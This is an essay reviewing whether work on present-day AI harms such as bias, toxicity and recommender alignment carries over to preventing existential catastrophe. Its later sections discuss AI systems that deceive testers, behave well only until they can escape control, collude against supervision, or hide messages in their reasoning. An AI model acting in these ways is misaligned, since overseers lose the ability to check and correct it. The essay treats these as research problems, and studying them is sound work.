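# Present-day AI safety work and existential risk: which research norms and stand-in problems carry over

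## The question and the terms it uses

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, spend much of their safety effort on harms that people already encounter, such as slurs, stereotypes and confident falsehoods. Other researchers worry that an AI system far more capable than today's could escape human control and cause an irreversible catastrophe. These researchers disagree about how much the work on current harms reduces the likelihood of that catastrophe.

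*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3, its large language model of the time, on human judgements of its outputs. The new models, InstructGPT, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The retraining gave customers a better product, but it is less obvious that it lowered the chance of catastrophe. GPT-3 had no means of escaping human control even before the retraining, so the work can have affected that risk only indirectly, through something that people learned or adopted along the way and that still works on far more capable systems.

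Existential safety is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or an equally irreversible loss of humanity's future. Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, treats it as an extreme special case of AI safety, which also covers the safety of self-driving cars. Many scenarios for such an outcome involve loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Present-day safety is work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, toxic output and unreliable answers.

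Many writers call these "long-term" and "near-term" safety, but both labels are misleading. Luke Thorburn and co-authors point out in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. Failures of control, meanwhile, might do serious harm within a decade. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström wants to drop the labels because forecasts of the time until AI could rival humanity have often shrunk from decades to less than ten years.

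Alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. The definition doesn't specify what designers should want, so a foul-mouthed chatbot is aligned if the company wanted a foul-mouthed comedian, and a chatbot that answers medical questions with bland, inoffensive refusals is misaligned if the company wanted frank answers.

Connecting alignment to existential safety takes a further argument, which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, summarized in a comment on Critch's essay. He argued that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people, so developers reduce the danger if they can better control what their systems try to do. Critch did not accept that this covers most of the risk. He assigned the largest share of his probability of disaster to problems other than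 individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and he named political instability and competitive pressure as examples of what perfectly obedient systems might add to the world.

Researchers use the word "proxy" for both stand-in problems and proxy objectives, but the two are different. A stand-in problem is one that researchers can study in today's systems to learn about aligning far more capable ones. A proxy objective is a measurable goal that developers use in training in place of what they really want. The slur case can involve both. Nobody can write "be decent to people" as a number, so the laboratory might reward its chatbot for a low score from a program that detects offensive words. That score is a proxy objective, and the chatbot can keep it low while still insulting people in clean language. A researcher might also study whether the chatbot stays polite in situations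 that its training never covered. This is a stand-in problem because the same question will arise for a system with access to a power grid.

The failure of a proxy objective can make a good stand-in problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The proxy objective was the evaluators' approval. Experimenters could detect the failure because they had another way to check the answers, which people may lack with a more capable system. The report calls this goal misspecification and contrasts it with goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong lesson from its training data. In its example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent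 ignored it and went to the old spot. A chatbot trained to avoid slurs could fail in either way, by satisfying only the word detector or by learning a rule that fits only the training conversations.

### How a language model learns to behave

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, much of it from the internet. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with any abusive language the documents contain. Ouyang and colleagues trace the original misalignment to this stage because predicting the next word of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

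Developers then fine-tune the model on examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.

The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any output a score. In the usual formulation, if outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3,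 which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. However, the model learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and the paper does not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

Training on written principles replaces many of those individual judgements with a short text. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle (for instance, that answers should not demean anyone) and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewrites. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, in place of the contractors, and those comparisons supply the reward.

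### How bias, toxicity and value-conformity are measured

A common bias test presents two sentences that differ only in the group they mention and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Ouyang and colleagues used two collections of such pairs: Winogender, which covers gender and occupations, and CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes. An invented pair in the Winogender style is "The engineer told the client that he needed more time" and the same sentence with "she". A model with no preference gives both versions equal probability, and the entropy of the choice, which measures how even it is, is then at its maximum of 1 bit. A 90-to-10 split in favour of "he" lowers the entropy to about 0.47 bits. Testers average the entropy over many pairs.

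To test for toxicity, researchers give the model the beginning of a text to continue. An invented example is "The other driver got out of his car, and I told him he was a". A classifier, human raters or both then judge the continuation for rudeness and abuse. Ouyang and colleagues used both on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of such openings. The 25% reduction occurred when the prompt also asked the model to be respectful, so it reflects instruction-following as well as any change in the model's default behavior.

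Value-conformity is how closely a model's outputs agree with a stated set of values or principles. Testers write the values down, ask questions that touch on them, and grade the answers for agreement. For example, if the stated position is that the model should oppose domestic violence and direct people to help, a tester might ask, "My brother hits his wife when she talks back. Is he wrong?" A grader might score the answer from 1 if it excuses the brother to 5 if it fully matches the position. In 2021, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison fine-tuned models on a small dataset written around target values, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the models then adhered to those values better on a question-answering task. A model can score highly even if the chosen values are bad. Researchers also dispute whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability.

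### Two research communities

The people who do this work belong, roughly, to two communities. In a 2022 guide for newcomers, Sam Bowman described the AI safety community as a project to keep future AI progress from ending in civilisation-scale catastrophe, with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He described the AI ethics community, which centres on the FAccT and AIES conferences, as a research and political project to minimise the harms of current and near-future AI and spread its benefits broadly. Bowman saw a small but real overlap in their questions and a difference in political style. Ethics researchers tended to be openly on the left and adversarial toward large technology companies, whereas safety researchers avoided contentious politics and built coalitions. He thought they differed because American or European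 regulation can do a lot about most present-day harms but cannot remove a global risk while a laboratory elsewhere continues dangerous work.

Bowman warned that the guide would date quickly, and it has. It listed the FTX Future Fund among the influential funders, months before the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures and made an existing quarrel between the communities public. The safety community also became much more political than the one Bowman described. By 2024 Häggström reported that large parts of it thought that solving alignment might no longer be enough, and that somebody might also have to slow the growth of capabilities.

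Safety and ethics researchers still publish mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one field. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% count as mixed, but a single keyword from the other field's list is enough to qualify. The analysis also leaves out company reports and preprints, although Bowman's guide names a preprint server and an online forum among the safety community's main outlets. The figures therefore describe only the part of each field that publishes at conferences. Official agendas have moved closer together than co-authorship has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the assessment of downstream impacts and of loss-of-control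 risk in one chapter, although this is only a weak form of integration.

### Three channels of transfer

Transfer occurs when progress on present-day safety makes an existential catastrophe less likely. It can happen through techniques and findings, research norms, or people and alliances.

Techniques can carry over from one present-day use to another. Ouyang and colleagues recount that reinforcement learning from human feedback was first used on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text, and then to train InstructGPT. They also found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It is much harder to say whether good conduct carries over in the same way to far more capable systems.

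Even a technique that works may not reduce the risk. Critch assumes that companies release a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level. If so, research on reliability mostly brings the release date forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano suggested instead that companies release a system once the sum of its reliability and speed passes a threshold. Research on reliability would then make released systems more reliable but somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates real release decisions, but neither of them offered data.

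Research norms are shared expectations about what researchers and laboratories must test, publish, disclose or refrain from. Critch thinks present-day technical research can help mainly by influencing these norms. When computer scientists show that AI companies can meet a public demand, such as fairness, the companies find it harder to call the demand unreasonable, and it is more likely to become law or professional custom. In scores he calls entirely subjective, he gave fairness research 6 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, and gave preference learning, which includes learning from human feedback, 1 out of 10.

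The channel of people and alliances covers researchers who move from one problem to another and groups that come to support each other's aims. Sometimes it depends on how the work is presented. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues set out open problems in machine-learning safety for an academic audience. Hendrycks later co-wrote a post that presents many of the same areas as ways to reduce existential risk and explains that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the risk.

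Any of these channels can work while the others fail. Suppose the laboratory with the slur problem finds a training method that still works as models grow, but only alignment researchers read the paper. The technique carries over, though no company's obligations change and the two communities still have no contact. Suppose instead that the laboratory relies on a crude word filter, useless against a system that conceals what it is doing, but lets outsiders test the chatbot before release and publishes all the results, including the embarrassing ones. If customers and legislators come to expect that of every developer, they can later ask for the same openness about a model's ability to evade oversight, even though the filter itself contributed nothing. In a third case, the filter fails and the laboratory publishes nothing, but critics from both communities meet while complaining about it and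 later campaign together for a law on catastrophic risks.

These outcomes also require different evidence. An experiment on a model can test whether a technique carries over, but not whether a rule about bias made it easier to pass a rule about catastrophic risk.

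## The case that work on present-day harms helps against existential risk

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a reply to a post by Paul Christiano, who had written that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Casper agreed with most of the post but objected to the idea that existential safety has little to do with work on current applications.

Casper gave three reasons for safety researchers to take current applications seriously. The harms from these applications matter in themselves, as health and animal welfare do. People who deal with these harms learn lessons they can use on more dangerous systems. The work also wins the safety community allies it would otherwise lack. Casper thought only the lessons and the allies might bear on existential safety.

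One of his examples is a self-driving car, which will meet things its training never covered, such as a mattress on a motorway. To make these cars safe, engineers need techniques for robustness, which keep a system working in unfamiliar conditions, and for anomaly detection, which let it recognise that a situation is strange and respond cautiously. An AI system that runs a power grid will also need both. For recommender systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube, the lesson would be how to infer what people truly want when it differs from what they seem to want.

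The other examples are about rules. To limit the harm from AI weapons, governments would need national and international laws that deter the use of deadly AI and set out how to respond to it. To address discriminatory systems and the misuse of text and image generators, they would need legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress. Casper welcomed the bureaucracy this would create because it could filter and obstruct risky systems.

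The argument depends on Casper's view that it is "incredibly hard to imagine" anyone making such applications go very well without developing many tools and governance strategies that others could adapt for higher stakes. People who doubt the existential risk can accept a similar conclusion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but argues that researchers can still reduce the risk by working on tangible problems, without making the risk a global priority.

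### Recommender systems as a stand-in problem

Casper wrote only one sentence about recommender systems, but Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had already argued at length for working on them in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), written for effective altruists.

Companies tune recommenders to raise easily measured numbers, such as clicks, time spent and daily users. Vendrov and Nixon wrote that these numbers are only weakly correlated with what users care about. Suppose someone opens a video site to learn to cook and spends the next hour watching celebrities quarrel. The hour counts as a success by the recommender's metrics, though the viewer may regret it. Clicks are a proxy objective here, and the stand-in problem is to find out what the viewer values and get the system to pursue it.

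Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to follow the choices people would make with more information and more time to think. For example, a site could send users a monthly summary of how they had split their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education. Users would then set the split they preferred, and the recommender would steer towards it.

They thought this work would also help with aligning AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. They listed five shared problems:

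- **Manipulation by adversaries.** Intelligence agencies and marketing companies constantly try to game the large recommenders, with more resources than any internal team of testers has.
- **Learning values from language.** A person can convey far more in a sentence than in a click.
- **Scarce human feedback.** Careful judgements are expensive, so developers need methods that combine a few of them with a lot of cheap data.
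- **Communication.** A system should be able to explain its choices and ask people what they meant.
- **Human limitations.** Many alignment proposals rely on people as judges, and recommenders produce the largest records of real human decisions.

Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers could test ideas quickly and discard the bad ones. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on alignment, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. They multiplied the two figures to get a 0.01–0.1% reduction in that risk. Vendrov had very low confidence that the figures meant anything, and the authors could imagine the true share being anywhere from 0.1% to 90%.

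They also described how success could backfire. If people came to see their recommender systems as benevolent, they might hand more decisions to AI. If the alignment techniques then stopped working above some level of capability, the project would have raised overall risk despite its technical progress.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the post had hardly any evidence that recommenders cause harm. In 2021 the authors added a correction accepting that this evidence was weak and speculative, but said their main argument was the benefits for AGI alignment. Shah also objected to that argument, saying that someone motivated mainly by AGI alignment should do whatever addresses it best, which he did not expect to be work on recommenders. He also did not think personal fit would usually change the answer, because some kinds of alignment research need the same skills.

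One of the authors replied that some changes would do good even if recommenders have no particular problem. Companies could optimise for what users think on reflection, let users state their wishes in ordinary language, and open the systems to outside researchers. Everyone would then learn which ways of interacting with AI turn out well. This is a reason to expect some benefit, but it doesn't show that the same people would achieve more this way than by working on alignment directly.

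The two also disagreed about how closely recommenders resemble the systems that worry alignment researchers. Shah argued that the core of alignment is an AI system acting deliberately and making plans in new situations, and that recommenders don't do this. The author answered that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning, can carry out complex new sequences of actions, and constantly meet new situations, unlike systems in the toy environments common in alignment research. Shah thought most of these recommenders just repeated what had worked before. Recommenders looked more attractive as a test bed in 2019 than they do now, because researchers can now use language models, which also have many users and which people can correct in plain language.

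Shah then imagined the proposed improvements going wrong. A company collects thousands of considered judgements, trains a reward model on them, and finds that it gives high scores to terrible content that was absent from its training data, such as posts encouraging suicide. He was warning against changing recommenders without a clear problem to solve. But his example also supports Vendrov and Nixon's argument, because reward models that fail outside their training data are a central worry for anyone who trains language models on human feedback.

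An engineer on Netflix's recommender raised the more practical objection that nobody had explained how to measure alignment with users' interests. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix serves the documentaries and more customers cancel, it is unclear whether the recommender has failed them or helped them watch less television, as they wanted. Without a measure, researchers cannot tell whether a method has worked, and the quick feedback that Vendrov and Nixon hoped for would mostly be feedback on clicks.

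Another commenter called the problem political, because recommenders already maximise engagement, as their makers intend. If alignment means doing what the designers want, such a recommender is aligned, and the fault lies with the company's goals. One author thought the bottleneck was research, and predicted that most companies would adopt a well-validated measure of user value even at some short-term cost to revenue.

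### What later work on recommenders found

Later research gave better evidence of a gap between engagement and preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but potentially reinforced views users already held. Stated preference is therefore perhaps a better proxy than engagement, but it is still flawed.

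Researchers have since tested alternative rankings on a larger scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a six-month experiment that randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their platform's default ranking or one of several alternatives. Its designers present such rankings as a way to reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. Success would be good for social media, but it would not show that the same methods help to control a more capable system.

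Tools have often moved from alignment and language-model research into work on recommenders, the opposite of what Vendrov and Nixon hoped for. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2020), Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell reviewed real recommenders that companies had changed to serve values such as fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. Companies usually had people label examples for one value, then trained a classifier on the labels. This worked for a variety of issues, but only one at a time, and companies seldom involved their users. Stray and colleagues therefore looked to alignment research for ways to learn complex values directly from the people affected. More recently, as *The Ranking Effect* (2025) recounts, Kolluri and colleagues used language models to let people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

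There is a stronger case that findings about users carry over from recommenders to language models. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply two decades of concerns about social media feeds to chatbots. A feed records what a user does, infers something about that user, adapts, and then records the response to its own changes. A chatbot with a memory can do the same, and it can also write a new answer to the user's latest objection. Every post in a feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow. Similarly, a chatbot might give a lonely user a hundred harmless-looking reassurances that together make other points of view harder to consider. Li and colleagues conclude that testers should follow users over time instead of only grading single answers. They present the comparison as a guide to what researchers should investigate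 and do not assume that chatbots have the same effects.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also offers slight evidence of transfer, because it cites earlier research on how recommenders shift their users' preferences. The citation proves only that the authors knew of that research. Still, manipulation of the people who give feedback could remain a problem in far more capable systems, so this link is more promising than anything about the ranking of posts.

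### Harms that accumulate

Some writers think that present-day harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. If they are right, reducing those harms lowers the risk even if no technique or rule carries over.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal nobody intended. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

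Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has polluted public debate, cheap connected devices have made cyberattacks easier, surveillance has eroded trust and civil rights, and automation has destabilised the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem was manageable alone but made it harder to recover from the others.

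*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that existing AI can be an existential risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the standard example. The paper argues that recommender systems may polarise the public, polarised politicians may refuse to compromise, and legislatures may then fail to pass laws against existential dangers. Misinformation may similarly reduce cooperation with vaccination or quarantine in a pandemic worse than COVID-19.

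The evidence for that chain is uneven. Milli and colleagues' audit supports the first step by showing that engagement ranking amplified hostile political content, but it did not measure whether legislatures pass fewer laws as a result. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe possible pathways without estimating how likely they are, and they mostly leave aside the ways AI could help people respond to the same dangers. The net effect could therefore be harmful or helpful.

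The main objection to accumulative existential risk is that societies recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that even civilisation-scale harm from AI may not be an existential catastrophe if people survive, can rebuild and still have meaningful control over their future.

Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and she points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a disaster might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her because economies and daily life largely recovered. In her own scenario, recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is possible, so she still needs an argument for why a terrible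 century would permanently ruin humanity's future.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people who see their society deteriorating tend to organise, protest and change the rules. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and assumes that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage builds up, but she doesn't show why organised resistance would fail. Jedlička's point is only partly reassuring, since he also expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

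*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an incremental route to existential catastrophe that is less open to the objection about recovery. As Jedlička summarises it, AI systems become more capable than human experts in one domain after another, and people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. They might then be unable to recover because they no longer have the power to change course. But this route requires AI much more capable than today's, so it gives less support to the claim that harms from current systems are already leading to an existential catastrophe.

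Even if present-day harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, not all present-day safety work is equally relevant. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social risks have no existential implications, and she chose those that could damage whole systems. On her account, work on cyberattacks, mass manipulation and surveillance is much more likely to reduce existential risk than work to stop a chatbot from using slurs.

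### Solutions that carry over and solutions that don't

Casper's premise is weakest where people can remove a harm by avoiding the difficult problem behind it. For example, a law could require social media companies to show the newest posts first instead of using a recommender. This would remove the amplification that Milli and colleagues found relative to such a feed, without teaching anyone how to infer what people value. Casper could fairly answer that this isn't a recommender going "very well", because people also want help finding things they like. His premise is more plausible if success has to meet that standard, but companies and legislators often settle for less.

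Safety work on self-driving cars may or may not help against existential risk, depending on the method. A company can prevent crashes by keeping its cars to streets it has mapped in detail and paying staff to take over remotely when one gets stuck, but these measures offer little help with a system that has to work where no map exists. A general method for recognising unfamiliar inputs is much more useful, and self-driving cars are a demanding setting in which to develop one. Even that method may not detect a system that hides its intentions, because it would have been developed on errors that involve no deception, such as misjudging a junction.

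Fixes for discriminatory systems are often specific to one use. An engineer who adjusts a hiring program so that it treats two groups of applicants equally has solved the problem for that program and those groups. The legal tools that Casper mentions are more general, but some are unsuited to an existential catastrophe. A court can compensate an applicant who was wrongly rejected, but compensation is useless if nobody survives to claim it. Requirements to test a system before release would carry over better because they apply before the harm occurs. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve every weapons strike would not cover an AI system inside a research laboratory, though governments might reuse what they learned about inspecting each other's software. In both cases, the benefit depends more on legal precedent and research norms than on technique.

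Kasirzadeh gives interpretability as an example of methods that have already moved from work on social risks to work on existential risks. Researchers concerned with social harms wanted models whose decisions people could understand, so that a rejected loan applicant could find out why. Researchers concerned with existential risk now practise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. The aims are related, but the methods can be quite different, since building a simple model that anyone can read is not much like taking apart a complicated one. Kasirzadeh does not trace which techniques passed from one group to the other, so her example is better evidence that they share an interest than that they share methods.

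Casper's claim is also hard to refute because almost any tool "could" be reworked for another purpose. Shah's objection sets a higher standard. Work on a present-day problem should teach more about alignment than the same effort spent on alignment itself. Researchers could meet this standard by taking a method intended for much more capable systems and testing it on a present-day problem. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post suggested doing this with iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal that people supervise a system with the help of other AI systems and repeat the process as the systems improve. One of the post's authors agreed that it was very much worth trying on recommender systems. The commenter also warned against solving the problem a little earlier with a method that doesn't scale, because companies with a working fix would have less reason to develop a method that might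 scale.

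## The case that alignment is a separate problem

Christiano, whose post Casper was answering, also wants researchers to try alignment methods on existing systems. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), he wrote that current models often do things their designers didn't want, so researchers can study alignment by experiment. He was particularly interested in training models to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people can't check what the models tell them.

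Christiano mainly argued that alignment is the ability to choose how a system behaves, whatever the choice. A developer that had solved it could decide whether its chatbot writes erotica or comments on the news, and a rival could decide the opposite. Customers would use whichever they liked, and legislators would decide what to restrict. As an alignment researcher, Christiano took no side in those decisions, except that he thought no developer should release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%.

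On this view, work on slurs can help with existential safety if the method gives developers more control over models' behaviour in general. A training method that gets a model to follow any written rule would be valuable even if the first company to use it writes prudish rules. Removing offensive material from the training data is less promising, because the developer can't easily reverse the decision and learns little about steering a model. One commenter on the post gave the example of Stability AI, which delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual content. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, presumably because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of them.

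### The worry about backlash

Christiano feared that companies would use alignment mainly to make their systems "extremely conservative and inoffensive". People who found those systems irritating might then turn against alignment, including the part meant to prevent a catastrophe. One reader was already complaining in the comments that alignment had become "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT than political correctness.

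The commenter who brought up Stable Diffusion thought the backlash had started. Users were angry about the filtering, and many seemed to conclude that they had to train their own models. The commenter knew of one person who had bought a machine with four high-end processors because of the incident, and had heard rumours of a second. That is thin evidence of a trend, but it shows how the backlash could cause harm, since people who learn to train their own models to escape one company's prudishness could also leave out its safeguards against serious misuse.

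Another commenter doubted that there would be much backlash if customers could find AI systems that suited them. The commenter thought backlash was likely only if a few large companies controlled all the competitive systems and made every one too cautious. In that case, people would have good reason to fear the companies' power, and some reason to blame alignment, since it makes the systems obey the companies. Christiano thought people would be annoyed even if they had a choice. He wrote that someone who finds most houses ugly inside is still unhappy after finding a nice one, because they had to search for it and still have to visit friends in ugly houses.

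Christiano also expected competition to keep AI companies' profits reasonable. He advised anyone who feared the companies' power to oppose particular uses of AI, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody can control AI. This is a good argument against leaving AI misaligned, but it doesn't remove the commenter's concern, because aligning AI with a company protects the public only if somebody can restrain the company.

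A third commenter proposed that OpenAI say prominently in ChatGPT's interface that it had aligned the system to raters it had chosen. Users who disliked the result could then blame OpenAI instead of the idea of steering a model. Another reader agreed with the post but found its title misleading because it seemed to separate alignment from present-day concerns altogether. This reader wanted the two research communities to collaborate more and suggested a title that separated alignment only from how companies currently use it.

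### Why a good test result can mislead

Christiano's position allows for a lot of transfer, but other writers think present-day problems leave out whatever makes alignment difficult. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave four reasons why an AI system could pass its tests and still be dangerous.

Karnofsky wished that AI safety were more like car safety. Engineers crash test cars and learn roughly what a real crash would do. Drivers then try the cars on quiet roads, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel, and any remaining fault usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky thought some AI problems were like this, such as toxic language, which is relatively easy to test for.

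Karnofsky named the first difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were caught using banned drugs. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had doped throughout his career and had run an unusually sophisticated operation to hide it. Similarly, if developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, the model may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at working out when it would get caught. Karnofsky thought this last change could still be useful if developers audited the system often enough in real use.

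Audits don't solve what Karnofsky called the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, two of Lear's daughters flatter him until he gives them his kingdom, then treat him with contempt. An AI system might similarly behave well only while people can retrain it or shut it down. Researchers already find it hard to predict how models will behave in conditions that differ from their training, a problem they call distributional shift. Karnofsky considered the King Lear problem arguably the worst possible case of distributional shift, because the system would change its behaviour when it became able to defeat humanity, and nobody can run a clean test of that.

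The third difficulty was that in 2022 researchers had few systems that deceived or manipulated their supervisors. Karnofsky compared their position to that of medical researchers who could experiment only on lab mice. He expected such systems to arrive eventually, but worried that companies would by then be copying and deploying them so quickly that researchers would have little time to study them. He therefore wanted researchers to deliberately train models, known as model organisms, to show early versions of the dangerous behaviour.

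A method that works on AI systems with human-like abilities might fail on far more capable ones. Karnofsky compared preparing for such systems to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. They might coordinate so well that developers couldn't use one to supervise another. They might also alter their own internal workings to mislead anyone who inspected them. Karnofsky didn't claim to know how likely this was, and he distrusted high confidence in either direction.

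Progress on toxicity may therefore be a poor guide to progress on alignment. A chatbot that produces slurs usually has nothing to gain by hiding them from testers, so a simple toxicity test can work. But something like the Armstrong problem can arise without any plan to deceive, as when human feedback made models more convincing but no more accurate. Researchers can study that failure now, but they can't yet study the problem of first contact.

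### Whether current models are the right kind of system

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, made a more sweeping argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Some researchers had become more optimistic after finding no sign that language models were secretly plotting. Ruthenis accepted their findings but thought they concerned the wrong kind of system.

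Ruthenis traced the fear of AGI to what people know about humans. Humans make long-term plans and deceive each other, and they get better at both as they become more intelligent. They also fight viciously over small differences in values. A more intelligent system with those traits could defeat humanity. If language models can't plot in this way, Ruthenis argued, then they aren't the kind of system people were worried about, and their good behaviour is no evidence of how that kind would behave. He compared using language models to learn about AGI to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win moral arguments with humans. Likewise, nobody would study the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from around 2000 and expect the findings to apply to language models, though both are called AI.

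Ruthenis predicted that companies could make language models a thousand times larger without the models developing goals of their own or ending the world. He also predicted that such models would never invent whole new fields of science, because the same limitation made them both safe and unimpressive. He expected companies to look for a way around this limitation. He feared that somebody would remove it with a small design change and still assume the system was safe because language models had always been safe.

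One critic replied that "nearly no data" was far too strong. The critic thought researchers should be able to learn a lot about AGI alignment from current systems, though more from careful experiments with model organisms than from watching how ChatGPT behaves. The critic would have accepted the more modest claim that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about catastrophic misalignment in more powerful systems.

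The critic also doubted that a powerful AI system must be able to plot in secret. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece takes one pass through the network. Perhaps models will never do much planning within a single pass, and will have to write out their reasoning to plan anything complicated. People could then read the plans, if the models didn't hide messages in the text. The critic gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while still having to write out complicated plans. Another commenter thought this much more likely. A third agreed that readable reasoning would be a great help, but said that developers weren't on course to make it trustworthy.

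Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, and narrowed his claim to say that researchers shouldn't assume AGI will share the limitations of current models, because they have little evidence that it will. This is a good reason not to feel reassured by well-behaved chatbots, but a much weaker reason to stop experimenting on them, since an experiment can also reveal that a method fails. Whether his argument applies to the systems that companies actually build depends on his prediction that language models wouldn't become capable planners.

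### When the judges are weaker than the system

Alignment may be hard to test even if far more capable systems descend directly from current language models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that many researchers work on techniques that might succeed now but will predictably fail on superhuman systems, because the techniques rely on human supervision. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback works only if people can tell which answer is better.

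In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar point about the evidence for any alignment method. Their paper examines a popular plan to have AI agents do the research needed to align their successors. They write that researchers can currently test alignment solutions reliably only on models less capable than humans. People can often spot misalignment in these models because the models write down what they intend to do or deceive in obvious ways. A method that passes such tests may not work above human level, and people may not be able to tell when it fails.

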